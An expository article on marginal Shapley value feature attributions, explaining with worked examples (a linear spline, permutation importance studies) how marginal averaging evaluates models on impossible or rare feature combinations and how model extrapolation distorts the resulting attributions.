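# Marginal Shapley values outside the data: how extrapolation distorts feature attributions in spline and tree models

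## Shapley values for a model's prediction, and two ways to leave a feature out

A feature attribution is the share of a single prediction that an explanation method assigns to one of the model's input features. The marginal Shapley value, one of the most common methods, can give two models different attributions even if they make identical predictions on every input that can occur.

*On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) describes a similar puzzle with decision trees. When two features carry overlapping information, a tree that splits on both and a tree that splits on only one can predict about equally well. The feature that the second tree doesn't use gets an attribution of exactly zero in that tree, but usually a nonzero one in the first. The problem comes from the step of the method that leaves a feature out, and the reason for that step comes from game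 theory.

### The game

Attribution is easy for a linear model, because each feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, use the example f = 2x1 − 3x2 + 4, with both features distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. At x1 = 1/2 and x2 = 1/3, the first feature contributes 1 and the second contributes −1.

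Masking one feature at a time and measuring how the prediction changes can give badly wrong attributions when features interact. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of a model that computes "x1 OR x2", with both inputs equal to 1. Masking either feature alone leaves the prediction at 1, because the other is enough, so both features appear irrelevant even though they alone produced the result. Looking at every subset of the features solves this problem, and game theory already had a rule for turning the payoffs of subsets into individual shares.

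Lloyd Shapley published that rule in 1953. It applies to a cooperative game, which consists of a set of players and a value function v that gives a payoff for every subset, or coalition, of them. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the company would earn 10 with Ann alone, 20 with Ben alone, 50 with both and nothing with neither. Ann adds 10 if she arrives first and 30 if she arrives after Ben, so her Shapley value is the average, 20. Ben adds 20 or 40, so his is 30, and the two values sum to 50.

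With M players the share of player i is

φi = Σ [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and s is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when all the players arrive in random order, so the formula is Ann's calculation with more people in it. For two players it shrinks to

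φ1 = ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})] + ½[v({1}) − v(∅)]

φ2 = ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})] + ½[v({2}) − v(∅)].

Shapley's reason for this average over any other was a set of four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v of the full group minus v of the empty coalition. (Game theorists usually set v(∅) to zero.)
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
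- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four, and the two-player case shows why. Let a = v({1}) − v(∅) be what player 1 adds alone and b = v({2}) − v(∅) what player 2 adds alone. The remainder, c = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), appears only when both are present. Each piece can be treated as a separate game, and additivity lets us divide each one separately. Player 2 is a dummy in the first game, so player 1 receives all of a. Likewise, player 2 receives all of b. The players are interchangeable in the third game, so symmetry splits c equally between them. Hence φ2 = b + c/2, which rearranges to the formula above. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch the same argument for any number of players.

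So the rule always splits an interaction equally among the players involved, even if one of them seems more important. For Ann and Ben, c is 20, so each gets 10 of it.

### From a prediction to a game

To explain a prediction with Shapley values, we treat the features as players. The explicand is the input whose prediction we want to explain. A coalition is a set of features that we hold at the explicand's values while leaving the others out. The full coalition's payoff is the model's prediction for the explicand, and the empty coalition's payoff is the model's average prediction. By efficiency, the attributions sum to the difference between these two payoffs.

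The value function must also assign a number to each coalition that contains some but not all of the features, but a model that takes height, weight and age has no output for height alone. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper behind the widely used SHAP software, substitutes an expected output for the missing one, on the grounds that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values.

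There are several ways to handle a left-out feature. One is to retrain the model on every subset of features, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in work before their 2010 paper, but the number of subsets doubles with each new feature, and the result describes a family of models rather than the one in question. Another is to set each left-out feature to a fixed baseline value such as zero, but zero is often an arbitrary point on the scale. In the 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko kept the one trained model and averaged its output over all possible values of the left-out features, weighting each combination equally. This fixes the problem in the OR example. The average output is 3/4 with both inputs unknown and 1 with either one known to be 1. Each feature therefore gets ½(1 − 1) + ½(1 − 3/4) = 1/8, and the two attributions add up to the rise from 3/4 to 1.

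Most people now average, though rarely with equal weight on every possible combination of values. They take the replacement values from background data, usually the training set or a sample of it. Two ways of doing this are most common.

Marginal averaging draws the left-out features from their overall distribution and pays no attention to the values of the held ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Here x_S stands for the explicand's values of the held features and X_rest for random values of the others. With data, one copies the explicand's held values into every background row, runs the model on each altered row and averages the outputs. In an example from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2013 paper, the explicand is (3, 5, 7) and a background row is (2, 4, 6). Holding the first and third features turns the row into (3, 4, 7).

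Conditional averaging draws the left-out features from their distribution given the held values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes step by step how to compute this from data. One discards every row that differs from the explicand on a held feature, then averages the predictions for the remaining, unaltered rows.

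### Both averages on four rows

A model that Rozenfeld uses makes the difference visible with very little arithmetic. It has two features and an interaction,

f = β0 + β1X1 + β12X1X2,

and the second feature only records the sign of the first: X2 is 1 when X1 is positive and 0 otherwise. Rozenfeld lets X1 follow a standard normal distribution, but four rows of background data will do here. Take β0 = 0, β1 = 1 and β12 = 2, so that f = X1 + 2X1X2, and let the explicand be X1 = −2, X2 = 0, where the prediction is −2.

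| Row | X1 | X2 | f | f after setting X1 to −2 | f after setting X2 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (explicand) | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | −6 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 6 | −6 | 2 |
| Mean | | | 1.5 | −4 | 0 |

The means of the last two columns are the marginal v({1}) and v({2}). The conditional calculation uses only the original predictions. Only row A has X1 = −2, so the conditional v({1}) is that row's prediction, −2. Rows A and B both have X2 = 0, so the conditional v({2}) is the average of their predictions, −1.5.

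| Features held | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| X1 | −4 | −2 |
| X2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| both | −2 | −2 |

The marginal attribution of X2 is ½[−2 − (−4)] + ½[0 − 1.5] = 0.25, which leaves −3.75 for X1. The conditional attribution of X2 is ½[−2 − (−2)] + ½[−1.5 − 1.5] = −1.5, which leaves −2 for X1. Both pairs add up to −3.5, the prediction of −2 minus the mean prediction of 1.5, but the two attributions of X2 have opposite signs.

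Most of the disagreement about X2 comes from the marginal v({1}) of −4. That value depends on two outputs of −6, which the model returned for X1 = −2 and X2 = 1, a combination that the definition of X2 rules out.

Another way to compute a marginal Shapley value is to treat each background row in turn as a single fixed baseline, compute the Shapley values against it, and average the results. Chen and colleagues point out that this always gives the same answer. In the example, the four baselines A to D give X2 attributions of 0, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. A marginal Shapley value is therefore an average of comparisons between the explicand and one other row at a time, and here the comparison with row C accounts for all of X2's attribution.

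Marginal averaging breaks only the dependence between the held features and the left-out ones. If there are five features and we hold two, the values of the other three come together from the same background row, so any dependence among those three is preserved.

When there is no such tie to begin with, the two methods coincide. If the features are independent, knowing the held values tells us nothing about the others, the two distributions in the definitions are the same, and so are v and the attributions. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out how they separate in a linear model, f = β0 + β1X1 + β2X2, whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The marginal attribution of X1 is β1x1 whatever the correlation. The conditional one, for features that are jointly normal, is

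φ1 = β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2).

The extra term vanishes at ρ = 0 and grows in proportion to the correlation.

Marginal Shapley values are also called "interventional", and conditional ones "observational". The terms come from the study of causation, which distinguishes setting a variable to a value from observing that it has that value. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, showed that the marginal average is the model's expected output after an intervention sets the held inputs. This intervention changes only the numbers given to the model, so typing 50 into the age field does not change the applicant's age. Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal" because "interventional" can be mistaken for a claim about changing the applicant.

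### What the axioms leave open

A prediction can have more than one correct set of Shapley values, even though only one rule satisfies the four axioms, because the axioms are conditions on the game v and we want to explain the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi attribute the difficulty to there being "two functions at work", since a player can be a dummy in one of them but not in the other.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum give a very small example. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores the second feature. Both features are binary and always equal in the data, where (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time. The prediction to explain is the one at (1, 1). With neither feature held fixed, the average output is ½. Under marginal averaging, holding X2 at 1 leaves the average at ½, and X2 gets a Shapley value of zero. Under conditional averaging, holding X2 at 1 discards every row with X1 =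 0, which raises the average to 1. X2 then gets ½(1 − 1) + ½(1 − ½) = ¼, the same as X1.

This result violates no axiom, because X2 adds ½ to the empty coalition in the conditional game and so is not a dummy player, even though it is a dummy input to the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect with real data. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, and the fitting procedure gave seven of the ten features a coefficient of zero. Conditional averaging still gave those seven features nonzero attributions.

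Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem has the same limit, since it holds "for a given simplified input mapping", which means someone must first decide what a missing feature means. Sarpong and Commey write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. In the four-row example, (−3.75, 0.25) and (−2, −1.5) are each the unique Shapley solution of a different game, though both games are built from the same model and table.

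Lundberg and Lee defined their values with the conditional average, then assumed that the features were independent, which turned it into the marginal average and made it practical to compute. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had done the same in 2013. Marginal averaging thus came into wide use as an approximation to the conditional average. Janzing and colleagues later argued that the marginal average had been the right quantity from the start, but other researchers still dispute this.

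## How marginal averaging produces inputs that never occur

Marginal averaging holds some of the explicand's feature values fixed, takes the rest from a background row, and runs the model on the combined input. It does not check whether those values can occur together.

Marginal averaging often combines feature values that can't occur together. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from census data with separate columns for marital status and relationship. If the explicand never married and the background row describes a husband, keeping only the explicand's marital status produces a husband who has never married. Rozenfeld imagines a model that uses a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Combining a child's age with an adult's licence status can produce a licensed driver under 16. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance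 without impossible data*, give the examples of people who graduated from high school before they were born, people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. The model's output for each of these inputs counts as much in the average as its output for a realistic person.

### The distribution of pasted inputs

Real rows follow the joint distribution of the features, P. Pasted inputs generally don't, because we pick the background row without looking at the explicand. Suppose the explicand is itself a random row. Then its held part follows the distribution of those features, P_S, the pasted part follows the distribution of the others, P_rest, and the two parts are independent. The symbol for such a product of independent parts is P_S ⊗ P_rest. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based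 group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, average these products over all the coalitions of M features:

P̃ = (1/2^M) Σ P_S ⊗ P_rest.

Marginal averaging depends on the model's outputs under this mixture, P̃, whereas conditional averaging depends only on its outputs under P. One can sample from P̃ by picking two rows at random and tossing a coin for each feature to decide which row supplies its value.

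The empty coalition returns a background row unchanged, and the full coalition returns the explicand. For any pair of features, exactly half of the coalitions take one feature's value from the explicand and the other's from the background row. With two features, the mixture gives the four coalitions the same relative weights as the Shapley formula. With more features, the formula puts extra weight on very small and very large coalitions, so we can use P̃ to identify which inputs can affect the attributions, but not exactly how much each one matters.

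### Impossible inputs

We now give the four-row example a full distribution, which the following sections also use. X1 is standard normal, and X2 is still 1 when X1 is positive and 0 otherwise. We keep the model, f = X1 + 2X1X2, and the explicand, (−2, 0), which has a prediction of −2. The mean of X1X2, which we call γ, is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The mean prediction is therefore 2γ, about 0.80, and the two attributions must add up to about −2.80.

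The covariance of the two features is also γ, because X1 has mean zero. Their standard deviations are 1 and ½, so their correlation is 2γ = √(2/π), or about 0.80. All the data lie on two half-lines, one with X1 negative and X2 = 0, the other with X1 positive and X2 = 1. The other two combinations of sign and indicator can't occur, but marginal averaging produces them regularly:

| Features held | Inputs on which the model runs | Impossible share |
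|---|---|---|
| none | real rows | 0 |
| X1 = −2 | (−2, 0) and (−2, 1), equally often | ½ |
| X2 = 0 | X2 = 0 with any normal value of X1 | ½ |
| both | (−2, 0) | 0 |

The shares are the same for almost any other explicand, so a quarter of P̃ lies off the support. Half the weight in v({1}) falls on the input (−2, 1). The output there is −6, and no observation could test it.

Adding features that are independent of X1 and X2 leaves the off-support share at a quarter, because the coalitions still separate X1 from X2 half the time. But adding more dependent pairs raises it. With five such pairs, each independent of the others, a draw from P̃ avoids every impossible combination with probability (3/4)^5, so about 76% of draws are off-support.

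Correlation is a poor guide to whether marginal averaging will produce impossible inputs. In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) simulate two features as the sine and cosine of a random angle. The features have zero correlation, yet every real pair lies on a circle. When marginal averaging holds either feature fixed and draws the other independently, the resulting pair lies on that circle with probability zero.

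### Rare inputs

Suppose two standard normal features have correlation 0.95. Every pair of values is possible, but real pairs stay close to the regression line X2 = 0.95X1. Given X1, the standard deviation of X2 is √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31, so only 0.3% of real pairs lie more than 0.94 (three of these standard deviations) above or below the line. Marginal averaging combines X1 from one observation with X2 from another, which makes the two values independent. The standard deviation of X2 − 0.95X1 is then √(1 + 0.95²), or about 1.38, and about 50% of the combined pairs lie more than 0.94 above or below the line.

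The same calculation for other correlations shows how quickly the problem grows:

| Correlation | Pasted pairs beyond three conditional standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% |
| 0.75 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 50% |

These are averages over explicands, and the problem is worse for unusual ones. At a correlation of 0.95, about 35% of the pasted inputs fall outside the band when we hold X1 at 0, and about 83% do when we hold it at 2. This is unfortunate because people often ask for an explanation precisely because a case is unusual.

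A rare input has a true answer, even if the training data contain little information about it. More data would eventually cover the region, and the model may be given such an input in use. A husband who has never married is an impossible input, so he has no true income to predict, however much data we collect. Mathematically, marginal averaging produces impossible inputs when P̃ gives positive probability to a set of inputs that has probability zero under P. The running example has such sets, but the example with two normal features doesn't. Models that agree on all possible data can receive different attributions only when such sets exist.

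With real data it is often hard to tell whether a combination of feature values is impossible or just very unlikely. Mase and colleagues point out that there are methods for flagging unusual inputs but no reliable way to say exactly where the support of a distribution ends. The youngest defendant's age combined with the longest arrest record in a dataset is presumably just very unlikely. For a model fitted to a few thousand rows, though, the difference may not matter much, because the model has no training data in that region either way.

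### When pasted inputs do no harm

Some models give sensible marginal attributions however strange the pasted inputs are. An additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each,

f(x) = β0 + g1(x1) + … + gM(xM).

When feature i joins a coalition, the average of gi(Xi) over the background data gives way to gi(xi), and every other term stays as it was. The contribution is the same for every coalition, so

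φi = gi(xi) − E[gi(Xi)].

Only the distribution of the single feature Xi appears here. An impossible combination of feature values doesn't distort the attribution, because the model's output for it is a sum of terms, each of which the data can support separately. Miroshnikov and colleagues give this result for independent features, but the marginal version doesn't need independence. This is why correlation didn't affect the linear model's marginal attributions in the previous section.

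Dependence can still make the fitted functions unreliable, because weight can often shift between two features that rise and fall together without making predictions any worse. The attributions are then accurate for the fitted model, but the data don't determine that model well.

An interaction is also harmless if its features are independent, because pasting then reproduces their real joint distribution. Problems arise only when the model combines dependent features in a non-additive way. Flexible models such as neural networks and forests of decision trees usually do this, even when the true relationship is a plain sum.

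### Evidence from permutation importance

The best-known experiments on this problem involve permutation importance, an older measure that Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. It shuffles one feature's column and records how much the model's error rises. Shuffling feature j keeps the other features in each row and replaces j with its value from another row, so the altered rows follow one of the product distributions that make up P̃. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) observe that in a model with both gender and pregnancy status, this procedure evaluates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. They later published the work with Zhou as *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

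For their main experiment, they simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All ten were uniform between 0 and 1 and independent, except that the first two were linked through a correlation parameter of 0 or 0.9. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 observations and averaged the importance rankings over 50 simulations.

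With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked the two correlated features above the three other features with the same weight, and frequently above the feature with weight 1.2. The linear models kept the correct order, as Hooker and Mentch proved they should. A fitted linear model is additive, and the expected permutation importance of a feature in it is proportional to the squared coefficient times the feature's own variation, regardless of the dependence between features. In a variant of the experiment, larger samples removed the overstatement when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

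A smaller simulation shows how the error arises. The outcome was x1 plus noise, and x2 had no effect on it but was closely related to x1. Near the data, a random forest learned this well, and its predictions hardly changed with x2. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree used an average from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it split on. The forest's predictions there varied with x2, so x2 appeared to matter. Neural networks failed in another way. One hundred networks trained on such data made similar predictions where there were data but disagreed elsewhere.

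Later work suggests that the distortion depends heavily on the model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-feature experiment. Random forests again exaggerated the importance of the correlated pair, but neural networks, which explained about 99% of the variance in new data, gave the pair nearly the same importance as when the features were independent. Presumably these networks had learned something close to the true sum and extrapolated it correctly into the corners.

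The strength of the dependence between features also matters, roughly as the table of pasted pairs suggests. Foote and Krizanc simulated blocks of three correlated features alongside independent ones and trained random forests on 500 observations. They compared ordinary permutation importance with a conditional version that shuffles a feature only among similar rows. The ordinary scores were much higher than the conditional ones at a correlation of 0.75, but there was little inflation at 0.25. When both blocks had a correlation of 0.75, the two independent features ranked last on the ordinary scores but first on the conditional ones.

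It is debatable whether the conditional scores should be the standard. In the ten-feature experiment, the true conditional importance of each correlated feature drops from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation parameter rises from 0 to 0.9, though its weight in the sum never changes. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, regard this as an error at least as serious as extrapolation. Their measure avoids both problems by adding up the effects of small changes to a feature, made close to real data. They compared it with permutation importance and with importance scores built from marginal Shapley values. The rankings agreed closely when the model extrapolated reliably, but their measure came closer to the known truth when the model extrapolated poorly. Pasted inputs therefore don't automatically distort a marginal Shapley value, and the effect depends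 largely on how the model extrapolates to them.

### Evidence from Shapley values

A model's predictions for inputs that never occur can be extreme. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted several models to the Boston Housing data, which record house prices in thousands of dollars for 506 districts. A linear regression with an interaction for every pair of features was the most accurate on held-out data, explaining about 92% of the variance. For one entry with a recorded price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0, the Shapley value of the property-tax feature was 448. The average price in the data is about 22.5, so the other features together had to contribute roughly −465 to reach the prediction. The model outputs used to compute this attribution included prices near −1,000, or minus one million dollars. A neural network and a random forest fitted to the same data were less accurate, but extrapolation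 had little effect on their explanations overall.

The regression's good test score did not reflect its predictions on inputs that never occur, because test data consist of real rows. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, note that even a model with no error on the data can have badly misleading marginal attributions if it differs from the true function elsewhere.

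Marginal Shapley values can also be wrong when the model handles the pasted inputs correctly. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In a normal point, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector classified every point correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier would give the five largest attributions to those five features. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often.

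The pasting created outliers. About half of the background rows are readings of the other hidden value, so keeping a few ordinary features and filling in the rest from such a row gives a mixture of zeros and ones. The detector flags many of these mixtures, correctly under the task's definition. Their high scores then enter the averages for coalitions that contain none of the five abnormal features, so ordinary features get part of the credit.

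## A linear spline that extrapolates along straight lines

The running example is simple enough that we can calculate its marginal attributions exactly and trace how every impossible input affects them. Rozenfeld does this calculation in the paper on model extrapolation and makes two complaints about the result. Both complaints describe a real oddity but don't quite identify its cause.

### A bent line written as an interaction

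A linear spline consists of straight pieces that meet at points called knots. Statisticians use one when a single slope won't do, for example when insurance claims fall steeply with a driver's age up to 30 and hardly change after that. The formula

f = β0 + β1X1 + β12X1X2

looks like an ordinary regression with an interaction, but X2 switches from 0 to 1 exactly where X1 becomes positive. To the left of zero, the product term disappears and leaves β0 + β1X1. To the right, the formula becomes β0 + (β1 + β12)X1. Both pieces equal β0 at zero, so the line bends there without a jump. Its slope is β1 on the left and β1 + β12 on the right, which in the running example means 1 and then 3.

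The formula also returns an output for the two impossible combinations, by linear extrapolation. A negative X1 with X2 = 1 gives the right-hand line continued to the left of the knot, and a positive X1 with X2 = 0 gives the left-hand line continued to the right. At X1 = −2, the real line is at −2 and the continued one is at −6. In general, the two lines are |β12x1| apart, so the gap grows in proportion to the distance from the knot. In our example, the continued line is always the lower of the two because the slope increases at the knot.

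### The four value functions

With two features there are four coalitions. If we hold neither feature, the model runs on real rows and

v(∅) = β0 + β1E[X1] + β12E[X1X2].

The mean of X1 is zero. The product X1X2 equals X1 in the half of the rows where X1 is positive and 0 in the rest, so its mean is the integral of x times the normal density from 0 to infinity, which is 1/√(2π), the constant γ. Therefore v(∅) = β0 + β12γ.

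If we hold only X1, the background rows supply X2 = 0 half the time and X2 = 1 half the time. The result is the midpoint between the real line and the continued one:

v({1}) = ½[β0 + β1x1] + ½[β0 + (β1 + β12)x1] = β0 + β1x1 + ½β12x1.

If we hold only X2, the formula is a single straight line in X1, and the background rows supply X1 from the whole normal distribution. Its mean is zero, so

v({2}) = β0 + (β1 + β12x2)E[X1] = β0.

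Marginal averaging returns 0 for both X2 = 0 and X2 = 1 because it ignores the relationship between X1 and X2. In the real data, X1 is negative whenever X2 = 0, and the average prediction in those rows is −0.80.

Holding both features gives the prediction itself, β0 + β1x1 + β12x1x2. For the explicand (−2, 0), the four values are 0.80, −4, 0 and −2. The four background rows in the first section gave the same values except for the mean prediction, which was 1.5.

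### The attributions

The two-player formula now gives

φ1 = ½[−2 − 0] + ½[−4 − 0.80] = −3.40

φ2 = ½[−2 − (−4)] + ½[0 − 0.80] = +0.60.

They add up to −2.80, as they must. The same substitution with symbols gives the attributions on both sides of the knot:

| | x1 ≤ 0, X2 = 0 | x1 > 0, X2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | (β1 + ¼β12)x1 − ½β12γ | (β1 + ¾β12)x1 − ½β12γ |
| φ2 | −¼β12x1 − ½β12γ | ¼β12x1 − ½β12γ |

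Some numbers make it easier to see what these expressions do:

| Explicand | Prediction | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | −2 | −3.40 | +0.60 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −1.15 | −0.15 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | +0.85 | −0.15 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | +4.60 | +0.60 |

The attribution of X2 is the same at X1 = −2 and X1 = 2. On both sides of zero it equals β12(¼|x1| − ½γ), which depends on the size of X1 but not on its sign. This is strange because X2 records only the sign of X1. It happens because the continued line is always below the real one. Switching X2 from either value to the other therefore lowers the output, so its actual value gets credit for the higher output.

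### Rozenfeld's two complaints

On the left side, both attributions contain a multiple of β12x1, which Rozenfeld finds unintuitive because β12 is not part of the spline there. On the right side, β12 is part of the spline, but Rozenfeld writes that the shares of ¾ for X1 and ¼ for X2 "seem to be arbitrary". Rozenfeld also asks why X2 should have any share that grows with |x1|, and warns that these biases can become large when β12 or |x1| is large.

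The complaints look separate, but they turn out to be the same one if we write the attributions in terms of the two slopes. Call the left slope L = β1 and the right slope R = β1 + β12. Then the coefficient of x1 in φ1 is

- ¾L + ¼R on the left
- ¾R + ¼L on the right.

On each side of the knot, the slope of X1's attribution is three quarters of that side's slope plus one quarter of the other side's. The left side only looks worse because we coded X2 as 0 there. If X2 were 1 for negative values and 0 for positive ones, the extra parameter would belong to the left piece and show up in the attributions on the right. The model would still return the same output for each combination of X1 value and side of the knot, so the attributions wouldn't change.

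Requiring attributions on the left to contain no β12 at all would also be too strict, because an attribution compares a prediction with the mean prediction, and the mean includes rows from the right. Even conditional averaging, which uses only real inputs, gives X2 an attribution of −β1γ − ½β12γ on the left. In the running example, X2 gets −0.80 and X1 gets −2.00. But the β12 term in this attribution is constant, and the objectionable part of the marginal attribution is the part that grows with x1.

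The quarter matters in practice because people often plot a feature's attributions against its values for many rows and read the slope as the feature's effect on the prediction. For X1, this plot would have slopes of 1.5 and 2.5, although the prediction has slopes of 1 and 3. The attributions of X2 account for the differences of −0.5 and +0.5.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from heart disease in which such a plot is wrong even about the direction of the effect. Among patients similar to a given patient, the marginal attribution of age rises with age. But if we raise this patient's age and hold the other features fixed, the predicted risk falls, because the other features' attributions change too. The paper shows that a model must be additive for every feature's attribution to depend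 on that feature alone.

To detect the problem, Günther and colleagues measure how much each feature's attribution varies among rows with the same value of that feature. For the spline, this check misses the problem in X1. X1 determines X2, so rows with the same X1 have the same attributions, and the measure is exactly zero for X1. A plot of X1's attribution against X1 would show a bent line with the wrong slopes and no scatter. The check does detect the problem in X2, whose attribution varies with |x1| while X2 stays at 0.

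### Where the quarter comes from

We can find the source of the ¼ without using the spline formula at all. Take any model with a binary X2, and an explicand with X2 = 0. When X2 joins a coalition that already contains X1, the value changes by

v({1,2}) − v({1}) = f(x1, 0) − [P(X2 = 0) f(x1, 0) + P(X2 = 1) f(x1, 1)]

= P(X2 = 1) [f(x1, 0) − f(x1, 1)].

The Shapley formula gives this change a weight of ½, so φ2 contains

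½ · P(X2 = 1) · [f(x1, 0) − f(x1, 1)].

The ½ is the probability that X1 arrives before X2 in a random order. P(X2 = 1) is the share of background rows in which X2 differs from the explicand's value, which is also ½ here. Their product is the ¼. The bracket is the gap between the real line and the continued one. At X1 = −2 the gap is 4, so this term contributes 1.00. For an explicand with X2 = 1, the same rule holds with 0 and 1 exchanged.

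The ¾ for X1 has a similar explanation. When X1 is added second, X2 already has the explicand's value, so X1 gets the slope of its own side. When X1 is added first, it gets the average of the two slopes. Averaging over the two orders gives its own slope a weight of ½ + ¼ = ¾ and the other slope a weight of ¼.

So the shares aren't arbitrary, though both depend on the background data. If we vary the share p of background rows that are positive but keep the distribution of X1 on each side fixed, the whole attribution of X2 for the explicand (−2, 0) is 1.20p. It would be 0.24 with a fifth of the rows positive and 0.96 with four fifths. The attribution is proportional to p because, as Chen and colleagues showed, a marginal Shapley value is an average over single background rows. A row with X2 = 0 agrees with the explicand on X2, so only the positive rows contribute to φ2.

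Sarpong and Commey show how strongly an attribution can depend on the comparison row. In their example, the model is x1x2 and the explicand is (1, 1). When the comparison row is (0, 0), each feature gets ½. When it is (1, 0), the second feature gets the full 1, because it is the only one that differs. Each answer is valid for its own comparison, but if the two features are always equal in the data, the coalitions in the first comparison require the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which can't occur.

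The spline has the same defect, and it affects more than the ¼ term. The rest of φ2 is ½[v({2}) − v(∅)], half the average change in output when we set X2 to 0 in every background row. Rows with negative X1 don't change. Each row with positive X1 becomes an impossible input, with X1 still positive but X2 = 0, and its output falls from the right-hand line to the continued left-hand line. The average fall over all rows is β12γ, or 0.80, so this term contributes −0.40 to φ2. The attribution of X2 is therefore 1.00 − 0.40, and both parts come from comparing a real input with an impossible one. This is unavoidable because X2 is a function of X1, so we can't change it alone without leaving the data.

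### The same formula with independent features

To test whether the formula itself causes the problem, we can keep it and make X1 and X2 independent. Let X1 be the stock market's return in percent. Let X2 be 1 for funds that borrow enough to triple their exposure and 0 for the others, where a coin toss decides which funds borrow. The fund's return is again f = X1 + 2X1X2. When the market falls by 2%, a fund that doesn't borrow loses 2%, and one that does loses 6%.

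A fund that lost 2% without borrowing (X2 = 0) would have lost 4 points more if it had borrowed. Half of all funds borrow, and X2 comes second in half of the orderings, so this comparison contributes ¼ × 4 = 1.00 to the attribution for X2. The spline has the same term, but here it is easy to defend. The parameter β12 belongs in the explanation of a fund that doesn't borrow, because borrowing would have changed the result. It also makes sense for the contribution to grow with |x1|, because borrowing matters more in a month with large movements.

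With independent features, the mean prediction is 0 and the −0.40 disappears. Marginal and conditional averaging both give attributions of −3.00 for X1 and +1.00 for X2, so Rozenfeld's quarter isn't specific to marginal averaging.

Shapley values divide an interaction equally between the features because of the symmetry axiom, so any objection to that division applies just as much to the funds. The two cases differ in the output f(−2, 1). For a fund, it is a prediction that we could check against funds that borrowed, whereas for the spline it is a point on a line that the regression has extended into a region where no row can ever lie. Using that point in the comparison introduces the error, which the Shapley formula then carries into the attributions.

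The size of the error depends on how the model extrapolates. A decision tree fitted to the same data would give a different output at (−2, 1), and therefore a different attribution.

### The interaction, divided in two

A decomposition of the model leads to the same conclusion. Any function of two features can be written as

f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2),

with a constant, a main effect for each feature and an interaction. There are many ways to choose these components, since we can move part of a main effect into the interaction and still get the same total. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that each value function of the usual kind singles out one choice. For two features, f0 is v(∅), and the other components are the three pieces into which the first section divided a two-player game: f1 and f2 are what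 each feature adds alone, and f12 is the remainder that appears only when both are held.

A feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it, so here φ2 = f2 + ½f12. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) derives the same formula for marginal Shapley values from a condition on the components, without using the game-theoretic axioms.

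For the explicand (−2, 0), the constant is 0.80, the main effects are −4.80 and −0.80, and the interaction is 2.80. Half of the interaction is 1.40, which gives φ1 = −4.80 + 1.40 = −3.40 and φ2 = −0.80 + 1.40 = 0.60, as before.

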